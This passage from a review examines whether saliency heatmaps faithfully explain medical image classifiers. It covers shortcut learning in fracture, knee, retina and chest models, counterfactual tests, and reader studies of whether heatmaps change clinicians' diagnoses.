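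In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) compared one ordinary network with five that other researchers had made robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image meant to cause errors. All six had been trained on everyday photographs. The team kept the learned features fixed and trained only a new final layer to detect fractures. They then attacked the networks by changing each pixel by at most 4 of its 255 brightness steps. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 93.5% to zero, while the most robust one's fell from 99.2% to 87.0%.

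Orthopaedic surgeons marked the important regions on 69 fracture radiographs, and the team calculated what share of the marked points fell within the hottest part of each map. The article does not report the share expected by chance, but a map that highlights a random 15% of the pixels should cover about 15% of the marked points.

| Network, from most to least robust | Plain gradient, hottest 5% | Plain gradient, hottest 15% | Integrated Gradients, hottest 5% | Integrated Gradients, hottest 15% |
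|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 31.7% | 62.7% | 29.1% | 57.4% |
| Swin | 26.0% | 59.1% | 23.2% | 53.3% |
| NIG | 20.9% | 48.0% | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Revisiting | 33.3% | 60.9% | 26.3% | 52.4% |
| Light | 17.5% | 40.5% | 9.8% | 24.8% |
| Ordinary network | 10.4% | 25.8% | 3.6% | 10.6% |
| Random colouring | 5% | 15% | 5% | 15% |

The robust networks' maps matched the surgeons' marks much better than the ordinary network's did. With Integrated Gradients, the ordinary network's maps matched the marks slightly worse than random colouring, even though the network diagnosed 93.5% of the test images correctly.

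Adversarial training probably improved the heatmaps, but this comparison cannot prove it, because the networks also differ in architecture and only one was trained without adversarial images. That network was also the least accurate, which might explain some of its poor overlap with the fracture site. More robust networks did not reliably produce better maps, since the fourth most robust had better plain-gradient maps than the second and third. A fairer test would train the same architecture with and without adversarial images and change nothing else.

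The 69 radiographs remained after the team removed rotated and duplicated copies from a test set of 506 images, about half of which showed fractures. If the training set also contained copies of these radiographs, the accuracies are too high. The article is also inconsistent about who marked the fractures, mentioning one orthopaedic surgeon, two surgeons and a radiologist in different places.

Even a large improvement in overlap would show better localisation accuracy, but not necessarily better faithfulness. Najafi and colleagues note that structures in the image tend to reappear in the gradient maps of robust networks. These structures include the edges of healthy bones as well as fracture lines. The team did not randomise the networks, but it did make occlusion maps. The surgeons looked at maps for ten of the radiographs and found that the occlusion maps identified the fracture regions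 best. This suggests that covering the fracture affected the networks' output, though the team's overlap figures do not include the occlusion maps.

### How 20 good maps can come from a method that fails

Sato's 20 matching maps are compatible with the failures that Venkatesh and colleagues found, even though both studies included Grad-CAM, partly because the studies counted different cases. Sato chose only fractures that the network had detected, and the 24 it missed were mostly only slightly displaced, so the harder cases were underrepresented. The chest study by Chapagai and colleagues gives an idea of how much this selection matters. On the Stanford radiographs, the hottest point was inside the outline for 54% of all outlined findings, but for 69% of those that the convolutional network had flagged.

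Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. Cheng's network received images 512 pixels wide, and the standard version of DenseNet-121 reduces these to a final grid of 16 × 16 cells. If the radiograph shows 40 cm of the patient, each cell covers 2.5 cm, which is much wider than a fracture line. Sato and colleagues say that Grad-CAM shows a rough area and not the line itself.

Such a map can pass one check and fail another. For example, suppose a radiograph has 10,000 pixels and the fracture occupies 100 of them. The heatmap has a blob of 500 pixels that covers the whole fracture. The heat varies at random within the blob, and there is none elsewhere.

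| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the warm area cover the fracture? | Yes |
| AUROC | 0.98 |
| AUPRC | 0.20 |

The AUROC is high because 9,500 of the 9,900 healthy pixels are correctly left unhighlighted. The AUPRC is low because it doesn't count those pixels, and only one in five highlighted pixels belongs to the fracture. This map can reasonably satisfy a surgeon who wants to know whether the network used the correct part of the hip, but it would be little help in finding a hairline crack.

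Finally, a single picture cannot show whether a map is stable. Cheng and Sato each reviewed maps from one trained network. Retraining that network from a different random start might have produced different maps with the same accuracy. Two equal blobs with an IoU of 0.250 share 40% of each blob's area, yet both can cover the same fracture, and a reviewer who saw either one would approve it.

Two maps that differ in this way may both be faithful. One network might detect a fracture from the break in the bone's outline and another might detect the same fracture from the angle of the femur, and accurate maps of them should then differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of different networks need not agree. But after a hospital updates its software, the heatmap may highlight a different part of a radiograph even though the diagnosis has not changed. Doctors could not tell from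 the maps whether the new network works differently or the heatmap method is unreliable.

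## Bone-image models that used shortcuts, and whether heatmaps revealed them

The doctors could settle that question if they knew what each network relied on. Researchers do know this for a few medical networks, because they found a shortcut by other means or planted one themselves. They can use these networks to check whether someone inspecting the heatmaps would have noticed the shortcut.

### A fracture network that picked up hospital routines

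In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used 23,557 hip radiographs from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, about 3% of which showed a fracture. They ran each image through an Inception v3 network trained on everyday photographs, condensed the resulting features to ten numbers, and trained a simple classifier on them.

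The ten numbers carried a lot of other information. The team trained classifiers to predict 19 more variables, and all of them did better than chance. Five of the variables described the patient, such as age and whether there had been a recent fall, and 14 described how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, the technician and the radiation dose. The AUC was 1.00 for telling apart the two most common scanner models, 0.98 for the manufacturer, 0.79 for whether the order was marked "priority" and 0.78 for the fracture itself.

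Most of these variables are related to fracture. Someone who has fallen and cannot stand is likely to go to the emergency department, which may have its own scanner, and the doctor there will probably want the image quickly. The team predicted fracture from the hospital variables alone with an AUC of 0.89, which was higher than the image classifier's.

A network that can recognise the scanner may not use it to predict fractures. To test whether it did, Badgeley and colleagues matched each test radiograph showing a fracture with one showing no fracture, taken from a similar patient whom the hospital had handled similarly.

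A hypothetical example shows why matching works. A hospital takes 1,000 hip radiographs on an emergency scanner, 90 of them with a fracture, and 1,000 on a clinic scanner, 10 of them with a fracture. A network that detects only which scanner was used, not fractures, reaches an AUC of 0.71. Its AUC falls to 0.50 if the test set has 90 hips with a fracture and 90 without from the emergency scanner, and 10 of each from the clinic scanner.

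| Test radiographs | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| All 5,970 | 0.78 |
| Fractures and randomly chosen controls | 0.77 |
| Controls matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Controls matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Controls matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the network did no better than guessing. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that it had predicted fractures indirectly, through the associated variables. Matching only on age and sex, as some developers do, would not have revealed this.

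Other researchers sometimes cite the result inaccurately. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which describes a tool for detecting shortcuts, says the scanner's identity predicted fractures perfectly, but the AUC of 1.00 was for recognising the scanner. The matched test also cannot isolate the scanner as the cause, because the team matched on many variables at once.

The network was also weak. It learned from only 572 fracture images, at a resolution of 299 × 299 pixels, and the team says the shortage of fractures may be why it relied on other variables. When the team repeated the matching on a stronger network, which Gale and colleagues built in Adelaide, the AUC was 0.99 both before and after. The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less strict. But that network first cropped each image to the hip joint and then processed it at much higher resolution, and both steps probably helped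 it learn what a fracture looks like.

Badgeley and colleagues did not ask clinicians to review heatmaps, so nobody knows whether the maps would have looked odd. A surgeon would have had to tell from the colours that a network was responding to the scanner or the urgency of the order, and it is hard to imagine a map that would show this.

### Beer, refried beans and knees

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) set out to show how easily a network finds such signals. They trained networks to predict from a knee radiograph whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans. They used more than 25,000 radiographs from a large US study of osteoarthritis, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. Neither is high, but both should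 have been close to 0.50 if a knee contains no trace of a person's diet.

Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the researchers attribute the signal to differences in X-ray equipment and to markers of the clinical site. People at different sites may well eat differently, so a network that recognised the site could do better than chance. Removing one of these signals helped little, because the networks then learned another that they had not used before. They could even learn the year a radiograph was taken.

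Some of the signal for beer drinking may come from the patients instead. Men drink more beer than women on average and have larger knees, so a network that recognised sex would predict beer drinking better than chance. That would still be a shortcut, but one present in the bone.

Hill and colleagues caution, in a remark quoted by Health Imaging, that a network's ability to learn to spot a variable "merely establishes potential". It does not mean that a network trained to grade arthritis uses that variable. Badgeley's matched test goes further because it measured how well the network could still predict fractures when the other variables were no help.

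*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls the heatmaps that came with the beans predictions spurious. Dartmouth Health's announcement shows some of them. An attribution method will highlight parts of a knee image just as readily when the model is predicting refried beans as when it is predicting osteoarthritis. If the highlighted area happens to lie on the joint, a surgeon who is told that the map explains an arthritis grade has no reason to object.

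### Shortcuts planted on purpose

The researchers in the hip and knee studies could not be sure which signal the network used. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by adding the shortcut themselves. Two of their three tasks were sorting radiographs of children's hands into five stages of bone development and grading osteoarthritis on knee radiographs. The third used photographs of dogs.

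The team altered the training images of a single class, such as the pre-puberty hands, by adding a hospital-style tag with the letters "MGH", adding vertical stripes, or blurring the background. After training, they added the same artefact to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as reliant on the artefact if more than 85% of these images switched to the altered class. They also trained normal networks, for which fewer than 10% switched.

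They then made heatmaps using the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Because they knew the reliant network used the artefact, they could compare each map with an ideal one that coloured only the artefact. The table gives the range of SSIM scores across the four methods, where 1 means the maps are identical.

| Comparison | Hand, tag | Hand, blur | Knee, tag | Knee, blur |
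|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network's map and the ideal map | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Normal network's map and the ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | not given | 0.41–0.63 | not given |
| The two networks' maps of a clean image | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.22–0.67 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well, the stripes about as well, and the blur badly. The gap between tag and blur may be smaller than these figures suggest, because an appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on blurred hands. The article does not explain the difference.

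In the second row, the normal network ignored the tag, but its maps still coloured the tag considerably. Guided Backpropagation scored highest on the tag in both rows, as expected of a method that tends to redraw sharp edges. Colour on a side marker is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it, which makes shortcuts harder to catch by eye.

The third row concerns a reviewer who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues argue that the two networks' maps are then too similar to alert the reviewer. For three of the four methods, however, the similarity on tagged hands and knees was below 0.40, which they class as weak. They do not report how much the maps of two normal networks differ, and in the chest study by Arun and colleagues, retraining alone changed some maps more than this. A reviewer therefore could not tell whether a difference came from the shortcut or from retraining.

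In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way to measure this and argued that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all. Its comparison also needs a network free of the shortcut, which a hospital that has just bought a system will not have.

A small experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision* is more encouraging. A network learned to associate a white square in the top left corner with cars. On images with the square, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map always fell on it. On images without the square, the hottest point still fell in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the plain gradient. A shortcut that always occupies the same place can therefore show up in a heatmap even when it is absent from the image. However, the experiment used everyday pictures, and the textbook adds that one has to know to check.

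### Reviewers who were not told what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a network for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The team told only one of two groups that the network might rely on an artefact. Some people saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw other kinds of explanation and some saw only the predictions.

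Among people who were not warned about artefacts and saw only predictions, the median rating was 4 for both the normal network and the one that relied on a shortcut. With heatmaps, the median was 4 for the normal network and 3 for the shortcut-reliant one. The heatmaps therefore made people slightly more wary of the faulty network, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues do not count it as a rejection. Warning people about artefacts did not change the medians for heatmaps.

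Only one group rejected the reliant network, with a median of 2. That group had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a chosen concept, such as "hospital tag", affects the output. Someone has to choose the concept and supply example images first.

This part of the study used the dog photographs, and the article describes participants' experience with machine learning, not medicine. An orthopaedic surgeon would know that a hospital tag is not a sign of arthritis, and would probably do better than these participants if a heatmap highlighted one. Medical knowledge would help less with a blurred background or an unfamiliar scanner.

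### Why colour can fall on the bone anyway

If covering a tag in the corner of an image changes the model's score, a good heatmap can colour that corner, and a reviewer can see that there is no bone there. Exposure, scanner noise and sharpness are properties of the whole image, so there is no specific area for a heatmap to colour.

Take an extreme case, a network that ignores anatomy and scores a radiograph by its average brightness. With N pixels,

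S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

The plain gradient is 1/N at every pixel, so its map is perfectly even, and a reviewer might at least find that strange. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value:

heat at pixel i = (xᵢ − 0) × 1/N = xᵢ / N

The map is a copy of the radiograph. If the background has a brightness of 0, soft tissue 0.3 and bone 0.9, the map gives bone three times as much heat as soft tissue and gives the background none. Once the software stretches the colours, the bone is red. The map correctly attributes the score, since bright pixels contribute most to an average and the attributions add up to the score. But the surgeon sees a well-placed highlight on the femur when the network has measured only the exposure.

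Occlusion does not solve the problem. A grey patch that covers 1% of the image can change the average brightness by at most 1% of the full range, so every position gets a tiny amount of heat. Stretching the colour scale then makes tiny differences look bright. Perturbation tests have the same problem, because the rest of the image still contains the signal after the hottest regions are removed.

A Grad-CAM heatmap depends on where the network's late feature maps are active. A feature map that responds to the fine grain of one scanner's images may be most active where the image has the most detail, which on a radiograph is often the bone. The surgeons who approved every hip osteoporosis heatmap could not have distinguished a network that used this shortcut from one that assessed the bone itself.

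A shortcut can also lie inside the right structure. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect glaucoma in fundus photographs. A network that saw only the optic disc reached an AUC of 0.78, while one that saw everything except the disc reached 0.58. This suggested that the networks were relying on the right structure, and the heatmaps highlighted the disc. But doctors judge glaucoma by the size of the hollow relative to the disc, and the size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. When the team slightly enlarged the visible area in one class of photographs only, the disc-only network separated the two classes perfectly.

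That test shows that the network responds strongly to size when size differs, but not how much it used size in the original photographs. The heatmap also came from a network trained on whole images. Still, colour on the disc fits both explanations, so an ophthalmologist could not have chosen between them by looking at the heatmap.

### Markers that heatmaps did expose

Heatmaps have revealed shortcuts. The best-documented medical case comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many teams trained networks to recognise the disease on chest radiographs. They often took the images of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks the same way and found that the networks lost half their predictive performance on radiographs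 from other hospitals.

Their heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also frequently highlighted the laterality markers, the letters that indicate the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the two collections. The heatmaps also highlighted arrows drawn on images later published in journals.

Besides producing heatmaps, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image and recorded the network's output. A marker in the style of the positive collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one in the style of the negative collection lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. This control addresses the objection that the heatmap method may highlight any white letters.

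The maps also coloured the edges of the image and the shoulder region, which is harder to interpret. The researchers suspected that patients were positioned differently in the two collections. When they moved the collarbone region to the top border of a radiograph, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose. A radiologist reviewing the maps informally could easily have dismissed the colour on the shoulder as noise.

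This shortcut was easier to find because the markers had a location that a heatmap could highlight, poor results at other hospitals had already raised suspicion, and the researchers knew how the collections differed. Sourget and colleagues also used heatmaps in chest experiments and found that a network treated pacemakers, which anyone can see and understand, as a sign of an enlarged heart. But they warn that such maps may miss less visible shortcuts, such as the noise of a particular scanner.

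Two 2025 papers try to learn more from heatmaps than a person can by looking at single images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up the heat in each kind of region over many images, which can reveal a shortcut that appears only occasionally. It used general images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) compares heatmaps for a disease with heatmaps for an attribute such as sex or race, to see whether the two predictions use the same places. For a hip model, one could compare the fracture maps with maps from a network trained to recognise the scanner. Overlap would be a reason to suspect a shortcut, though two networks can use the same place for different reasons.

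### Changing the scan instead of colouring it

A counterfactual image is a real scan altered to show how it might look if one thing were different. If a researcher changes the scanner's style or the patient's position but not the disease, a sound network's prediction should stay the same. This test works for shortcuts that are spread across the image because the researcher doesn't have to locate them.

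DeGrave and colleagues used an early form of the technique, training generative networks to make COVID-negative radiographs resemble positive ones and vice versa. The lungs in the generated images became denser or clearer, as expected, but the markers and the brightness along the image borders also changed.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) made the technique more selective. It changes a chest radiograph's view, the direction in which the X-rays pass through the body. This alters the whole image, and hospitals often choose the view according to how ill the patient is. The researchers trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on data in which view and disease were correlated. Under the strongest bias, adding counterfactual images to the training data reduced the change rate, a measure of reliance on the view, from 0.593 to 0.115.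 Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed this reliance if the test images had the same bias.

The technique depends on the generator changing only what it is supposed to change. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) took this more seriously than most in *RoentMod*, which describes a system that adds a chosen disease to a real chest radiograph. Two radiology readers checked 800 of the edited images without knowing which disease each was meant to show. They judged 93% realistic, and for six of the eight diseases they found the intended disease in 89% to 99% of the images.

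Cooke and colleagues then gave the edited images to four widely used chest models. Adding one disease raised the predictions for other diseases that were absent. In the model least prone to this, adding a lung mass still raised the other predictions by 20 to 58 percentile points. The researchers conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut for another.

The readers' check also gives reason for caution about that conclusion. The readers saw an unrequested enlarged heart in 92% of the images with added fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those for each of the other diseases. A model may therefore be right to raise its prediction of an enlarged heart on such images. That cannot explain everything, since adding fluid in the lungs also changed the predictions for hernia, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Training on the edited images largely removed the shortcut but introduced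 a milder fault in the other direction, because the new model tended to underestimate one disease when another was present.

Another method for diffuse signals needs no generated images. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes giving a network an additional output for an attribute such as age, and using it to vary how strongly the network encodes that attribute. If the diagnoses change as the encoding does, the network is probably using age. To test the method, the researchers strengthened or weakened the link between age and disease in the training data. In one version, they selectively removed patients until those with fluid around the lungs were on average about 11 years older than those without. Networks trained on these data encoded age more strongly, even without the additional output. The method requires retraining, so only a developer can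 use it, and someone must first suspect that the network is using age.

All of these experiments used chest radiographs. A developer of a hip or knee model could easily adapt the simplest of them by swapping side markers, adjusting the exposure or adding another scanner's noise to a few hundred images and recording how often the diagnosis changes. Clinicians would still need to confirm that the altered radiographs look real and show the same disease. It is less clear whether clinicians can also use counterfactual images to find a model's faults. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) proposes such images for that purpose but leaves the question to future work.

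## Whether seeing the heatmap improves a clinician's diagnosis

A heatmap that cannot expose a shortcut might still help a doctor spot a small haemorrhage. To test this in a reader study, researchers ask clinicians to diagnose scans with and without the heatmap, then compare the diagnoses with a reference standard. The study measures how accurate the clinicians' diagnoses are, regardless of their opinion of the heatmap.

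### Ten readers grade diabetic retinopathy

Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, recruited five general ophthalmologists, four retina specialists and a retina fellow. The ten doctors graded 1,796 fundus photographs from 1,612 diabetic patients on a five-step severity scale. They worked unaided, with a bar chart of the model's predictions for the five grades, or with both the bar chart and an Integrated Gradients heatmap. Taly had helped to invent Integrated Gradients.

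An earlier summary of the experiment covers nine readers and 1,804 photographs. Google lists it under Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019), with almost the same title as the published version. The first row of the table comes from the summary, and the other two come from the published version.

| | Unaided | Grades only | Grades plus heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grade, eyes with retinopathy | 47.5% | 56.9% | 61.5% |
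| Sensitivity, moderate or worse retinopathy | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Specificity, moderate or worse retinopathy | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |

In eyes with retinopathy, seeing the model's grades raised readers' accuracy by 9.4 percentage points, and adding the heatmap raised it by another 4.6. Each accuracy estimate has an uncertainty of about 5.5 points, so the heatmap's contribution could be smaller or larger. The model alone graded 57.5% of these eyes correctly.

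In eyes without retinopathy, the readers became less accurate when they saw the heatmap (p = 0.006). This matters because most people who attend screening don't have retinopathy. About 70% of the photographs in the study showed none, according to an interview with Ehsan Rahimy, another member of the team, in Modern Retina (2019). A gain of 4.6 points in the other 30% raises overall accuracy by only 1.4 points, and a loss of 2 points in the 70% would cancel it. Sayres and colleagues conclude that for most cases the heatmap and grades together were only as effective as the grades alone.

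The heatmap may have misled readers because an attribution method can also highlight parts of a healthy retina. A reader who sees a highlighted spot there may look at it more closely and mistake a normal variation for a microaneurysm.

Google's announcement, *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018), reports the gains in accuracy and confidence but not the loss of accuracy in healthy eyes. It illustrates the benefit with two photographs, and in both, the readers who graded correctly had seen only the model's grades, without a heatmap. For one photograph, the model rated "no retinopathy" most likely but gave some weight to "moderate". Two of three unaided ophthalmologists missed the disease, while all three who saw a bar chart of the model's grades graded it correctly. A chart that shows the model's uncertainty can therefore prompt a second look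 without a heatmap.

The heatmap did seem to help in some situations. Taly and colleagues list eyes with retinopathy where the model was uncertain, poor photographs, and advanced disease with signs that readers often missed, such as scars from laser treatment. It makes sense that a heatmap would help in these cases, but the results need confirmation in new data because some differences between small groups will arise by chance.

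With either kind of assistance, general ophthalmologists only matched the model's accuracy, while retina specialists began to exceed it, according to Medical Xpress (2019). The specialists may have been better at judging when to overrule the model. Grading took longer with assistance, but readers sped up during the experiment, most of all with the heatmap. A short study may therefore overstate how much time a heatmap adds.

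### False alarms in the Mexican trial

Noriega, Meizner and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment at an eye hospital in Mexico City for *Screening Diabetic Retinopathy Using an Automated Retinal Image Analysis System*. Seventeen ophthalmologists training as retina specialists used photographs from 100 patients to decide who needed referral. Half of the patients did, according to the majority of three retina specialists.

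Each ophthalmologist judged 15 photographs unaided, then 30 more with help from the model. The help alternated at random between the model's answer alone ("referable" or "non-referable") and the answer with the model's level of confidence and a heatmap.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 87.3% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| With the answer | 93.3% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
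| With the answer, confidence and heatmap | 91.5% | 79.0% | 85.3% |
| Model alone | 95.2% | 90.0% | 92.6% |

Seeing the AI's answer alone helped the ophthalmologists on both measures. When they also saw the confidence level and heatmap, their specificity fell by about ten points, and the average of the two measures was slightly lower than with no AI help.

The two kinds of help alternated at random, so the trial can separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the extra information, but it cannot separate the effects of the heatmap and the confidence level, which always appeared together. In a survey afterwards, some ophthalmologists described the heatmaps as useful and the confidence bar as confusing, so the bar may be to blame, though people often cannot tell what influenced their decisions. The comparison with unaided reading is even weaker, because the unaided photographs always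 came first and the ophthalmologists may have improved with practice or grown tired.

Misplaced trust in the model cannot explain all the extra false alarms. With the heatmap and confidence level, the ophthalmologists wrongly referred 21% of the patients who did not need referral, while the model wrongly referred about 10%. Even if they had copied all the model's false alarms, about half of their own would have been for patients the model had correctly cleared. Something in the display apparently led them to doubt a correct answer, perhaps a low confidence level or the heatmap, which marked the pixels that counted towards referral. Each ophthalmologist saw only about eight patients who did not need referral with this display, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

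A developer could hide the heatmap whenever the model finds no disease. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes NaIA-RD, a screening system that groups the hottest pixels of an Integrated Gradients map and circles them only when the model predicts retinopathy. This leaves healthy eyes unmarked when the model clears them, but false alarms still come with circles.

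### The comparison that isolates a heatmap

To measure what a heatmap adds, researchers need to compare clinicians who see the model's answer with clinicians who see the same answer and the heatmap. Everything else on the screen should be the same, including any confidence level. A comparison with unaided clinicians measures the combined effect of the answer and the heatmap, and the answer alone may account for the whole difference.

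Studies also need to report the results separately for the model's correct and incorrect answers, because a heatmap can help with one and harm with the other. This could happen, for example, if the heatmap made clinicians more willing to accept whatever the model concluded.

| Clinicians' accuracy | Model right | Model wrong | Overall, model 90% accurate | Overall, model 75% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
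| With the answer | 92% | 50% | 87.8% | 81.5% |
| With the answer and heatmap | 96% | 30% | 89.4% | 79.5% |

At a hospital where the model is right 90% of the time, the heatmap appears to help. At a hospital where it is right 75% of the time, the same heatmap does harm. If p is the model's accuracy, the heatmap gains 4 points on a share p of the cases and loses 20 points on the rest, so it helps only if

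4p > 20(1 − p), or p > 0.83

The loss in the second column is over-reliance, which means that a clinician accepts a wrong answer they would otherwise have rejected. A study that tests a heatmap only with a very accurate model could easily miss this. Jang and colleagues' hip osteoporosis network was about 81% accurate in Seoul and 72% at the other hospital, so the accuracy that makes a heatmap safe in one place may not hold in another.

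A useful study would also give some clinicians the AI's answer with a control map in place of the real heatmap. If they did as well as those who saw the real one, the benefit would have come from something other than the heatmap's content, such as a longer look at the scan.

### Six ophthalmologists and a network with a built-in map

The three conditions in Sayres and colleagues' study separate the effect of the heatmap from the effect of the grades. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison for early diabetic retinopathy and also looked separately at the network's right and wrong answers.

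Their network is a BagNet, the type that other researchers had used to predict sex from the retina. It examines overlapping patches of 33 × 33 pixels in a photograph 512 pixels wide and gives each patch i a number Aᵢ for its evidence of disease. The score is the average over all N patches:

S = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_N) / N

The numbers Aᵢ are also the heatmap, so nobody has to estimate each patch's contribution afterwards. During training, the team added a penalty λ Σ|Aᵢ| to the usual measure of error, which pushes the evidence in most patches towards zero and leaves only a few hot spots. The map accurately shows which patches raised the score, but not what the network detected inside them.

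On the team's own test set, the BagNet was only slightly less accurate than an ordinary ResNet50 (90.6% compared with 91.4%), although its AUC was also lower (0.904 compared with 0.935). About 94% of the regions that the BagNet highlighted contained a lesion that ophthalmologists had marked, compared with 66% for Guided Backpropagation on the ResNet50.

Six ophthalmologists then judged whether photographs showed retinopathy, first unaided, then with the network's answer and confidence, and finally also with up to 12 boxes around the strongest evidence. Each task had 20 photographs of healthy eyes, 20 of mild retinopathy and 20 of moderate retinopathy, chosen so that the network was right on 15 in each group. The figures for moderate retinopathy below are calculated from the other figures.

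| Ophthalmologists' accuracy | Unaided | With answer and confidence | With boxes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Healthy | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Mild retinopathy | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Moderate retinopathy | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.8% |
| Seconds per photograph | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |

Most of the improvement came from the AI's answer alone. The boxes added less than three points overall, a difference that could easily be chance. They seemed to help most with mild retinopathy, where a doctor may have to find a single microaneurysm, but even there the gain over the answer alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Djoumessi and colleagues correctly emphasise that only the version with boxes significantly improved on unaided reading for mild disease, but that comparison measures the combined effect of the answer and the boxes.

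The boxes had a clearer effect on speed, saving about four seconds per photograph (p < 0.0001). Some of that saving could come from practice if the ophthalmologists did the three tasks in the order the article describes them. Three of the six had also co-written the study and marked lesions for it, so they may have been unusually comfortable with the boxes.

The article reports that when the network was right, the ophthalmologists were significantly more accurate with the boxes than with the answer alone (p < 0.0001). This is hard to reconcile with the totals, because the boxes added about ten correct judgements in 360. That would not normally give such a small p-value unless accuracy had fallen sharply on the cases the network got wrong, and the article reports no such fall.

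When the network was wrong, the team detected neither benefit nor harm from either kind of help. It concludes that the network's errors did not impair the doctors' decisions, in contrast to earlier studies of AI assistance. The evidence for this is thin, because the network was wrong on 15 photographs and only five of those were healthy eyes it had classified as diseased, where boxes would support a false alarm. With six people judging five photographs, the study could detect only a very large effect. When the network was wrong, the ophthalmologists also decided faster with the boxes than with the answer alone (p = 0.003), which could mean that they checked its errors less carefully.

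In the preprint of their study, Djoumessi and colleagues report that a search up to May 2024 found 17 articles on interpretable machine learning for clinical decisions, none of which evaluated its system in a reader study.

### A fracture report with heatmaps from another network

Three physicians tested MSK-LLaVA, the system that writes reports on bone radiographs, and received its reports and the heatmaps together. Lee and colleagues found that this help raised the physicians' sensitivity for fractures from 76.6% to 94.3% and made them read about 16% faster. Specificity went from 96.1% to 94.2%, a change that could be due to chance. As with Sato's residents, the heatmaps' share of the gain is unknown because the physicians never used them without the reports.

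The physicians could switch the Grad-CAM heatmaps on and off. They would probably switch them on for difficult cases, so a record of when they did so would not isolate the heatmaps' effect.

The heatmaps in the reader study also came from a different network than the reports did. Lee and colleagues first trained a fracture classifier, then used it as the starting point for the part of MSK-LLaVA that processes images, but they made the heatmaps from the original classifier. A physician who switched on the heatmap to see why the report mentioned a fracture therefore saw an explanation of another network's prediction, much as in Google's study of heart risk.

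The heatmap's colours also showed the classifier's estimated probability of fracture. They became stronger as the probability rose and disappeared below 50%, so a physician who saw no colour could infer that the classifier had found no fracture. Removing the heatmap would therefore take away a second opinion as well as the highlighted location. A fair test would show both groups the classifier's probability and only one group the location.

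The reports alone classified 94.0% of the study's 116 examinations correctly for fracture, almost the same as the 94.3% that the physicians achieved with help. The physicians may have followed the reports in most cases, which would have been reasonable for such inexperienced doctors.

### Twelve radiographers who rarely changed their minds

More experienced readers may hardly respond to a heatmap. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 12 reporting radiographers from across the UK, who have postgraduate training and write diagnoses themselves. Each examined 18 sets of upper-limb radiographs from MURA, the collection Venkatesh and colleagues had used. They first gave their own diagnosis, then saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, and finally saw the network's answer, "pathology" or "no pathology".

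| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| Heatmap agreed fully with the abnormal areas they had marked | 32 of 144 (22.2%) |
| Heatmap agreed partly | 46 of 144 (31.9%) |
| Heatmap did not agree at all | 66 of 144 (45.8%) |
| Network's diagnosis matched the radiographers' consensus | 26 of 30 examinations (86.7%) |
| Would change their diagnosis | 2 of 216 |
| Might change it | 35 of 216 |
| Would keep it | 179 of 216 |

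The radiographers rejected almost half of the heatmaps for images they considered abnormal, although the network's diagnosis usually matched theirs. They were stricter than the surgeons in Seoul, perhaps because they had decided where the abnormality was before they saw the heatmap.

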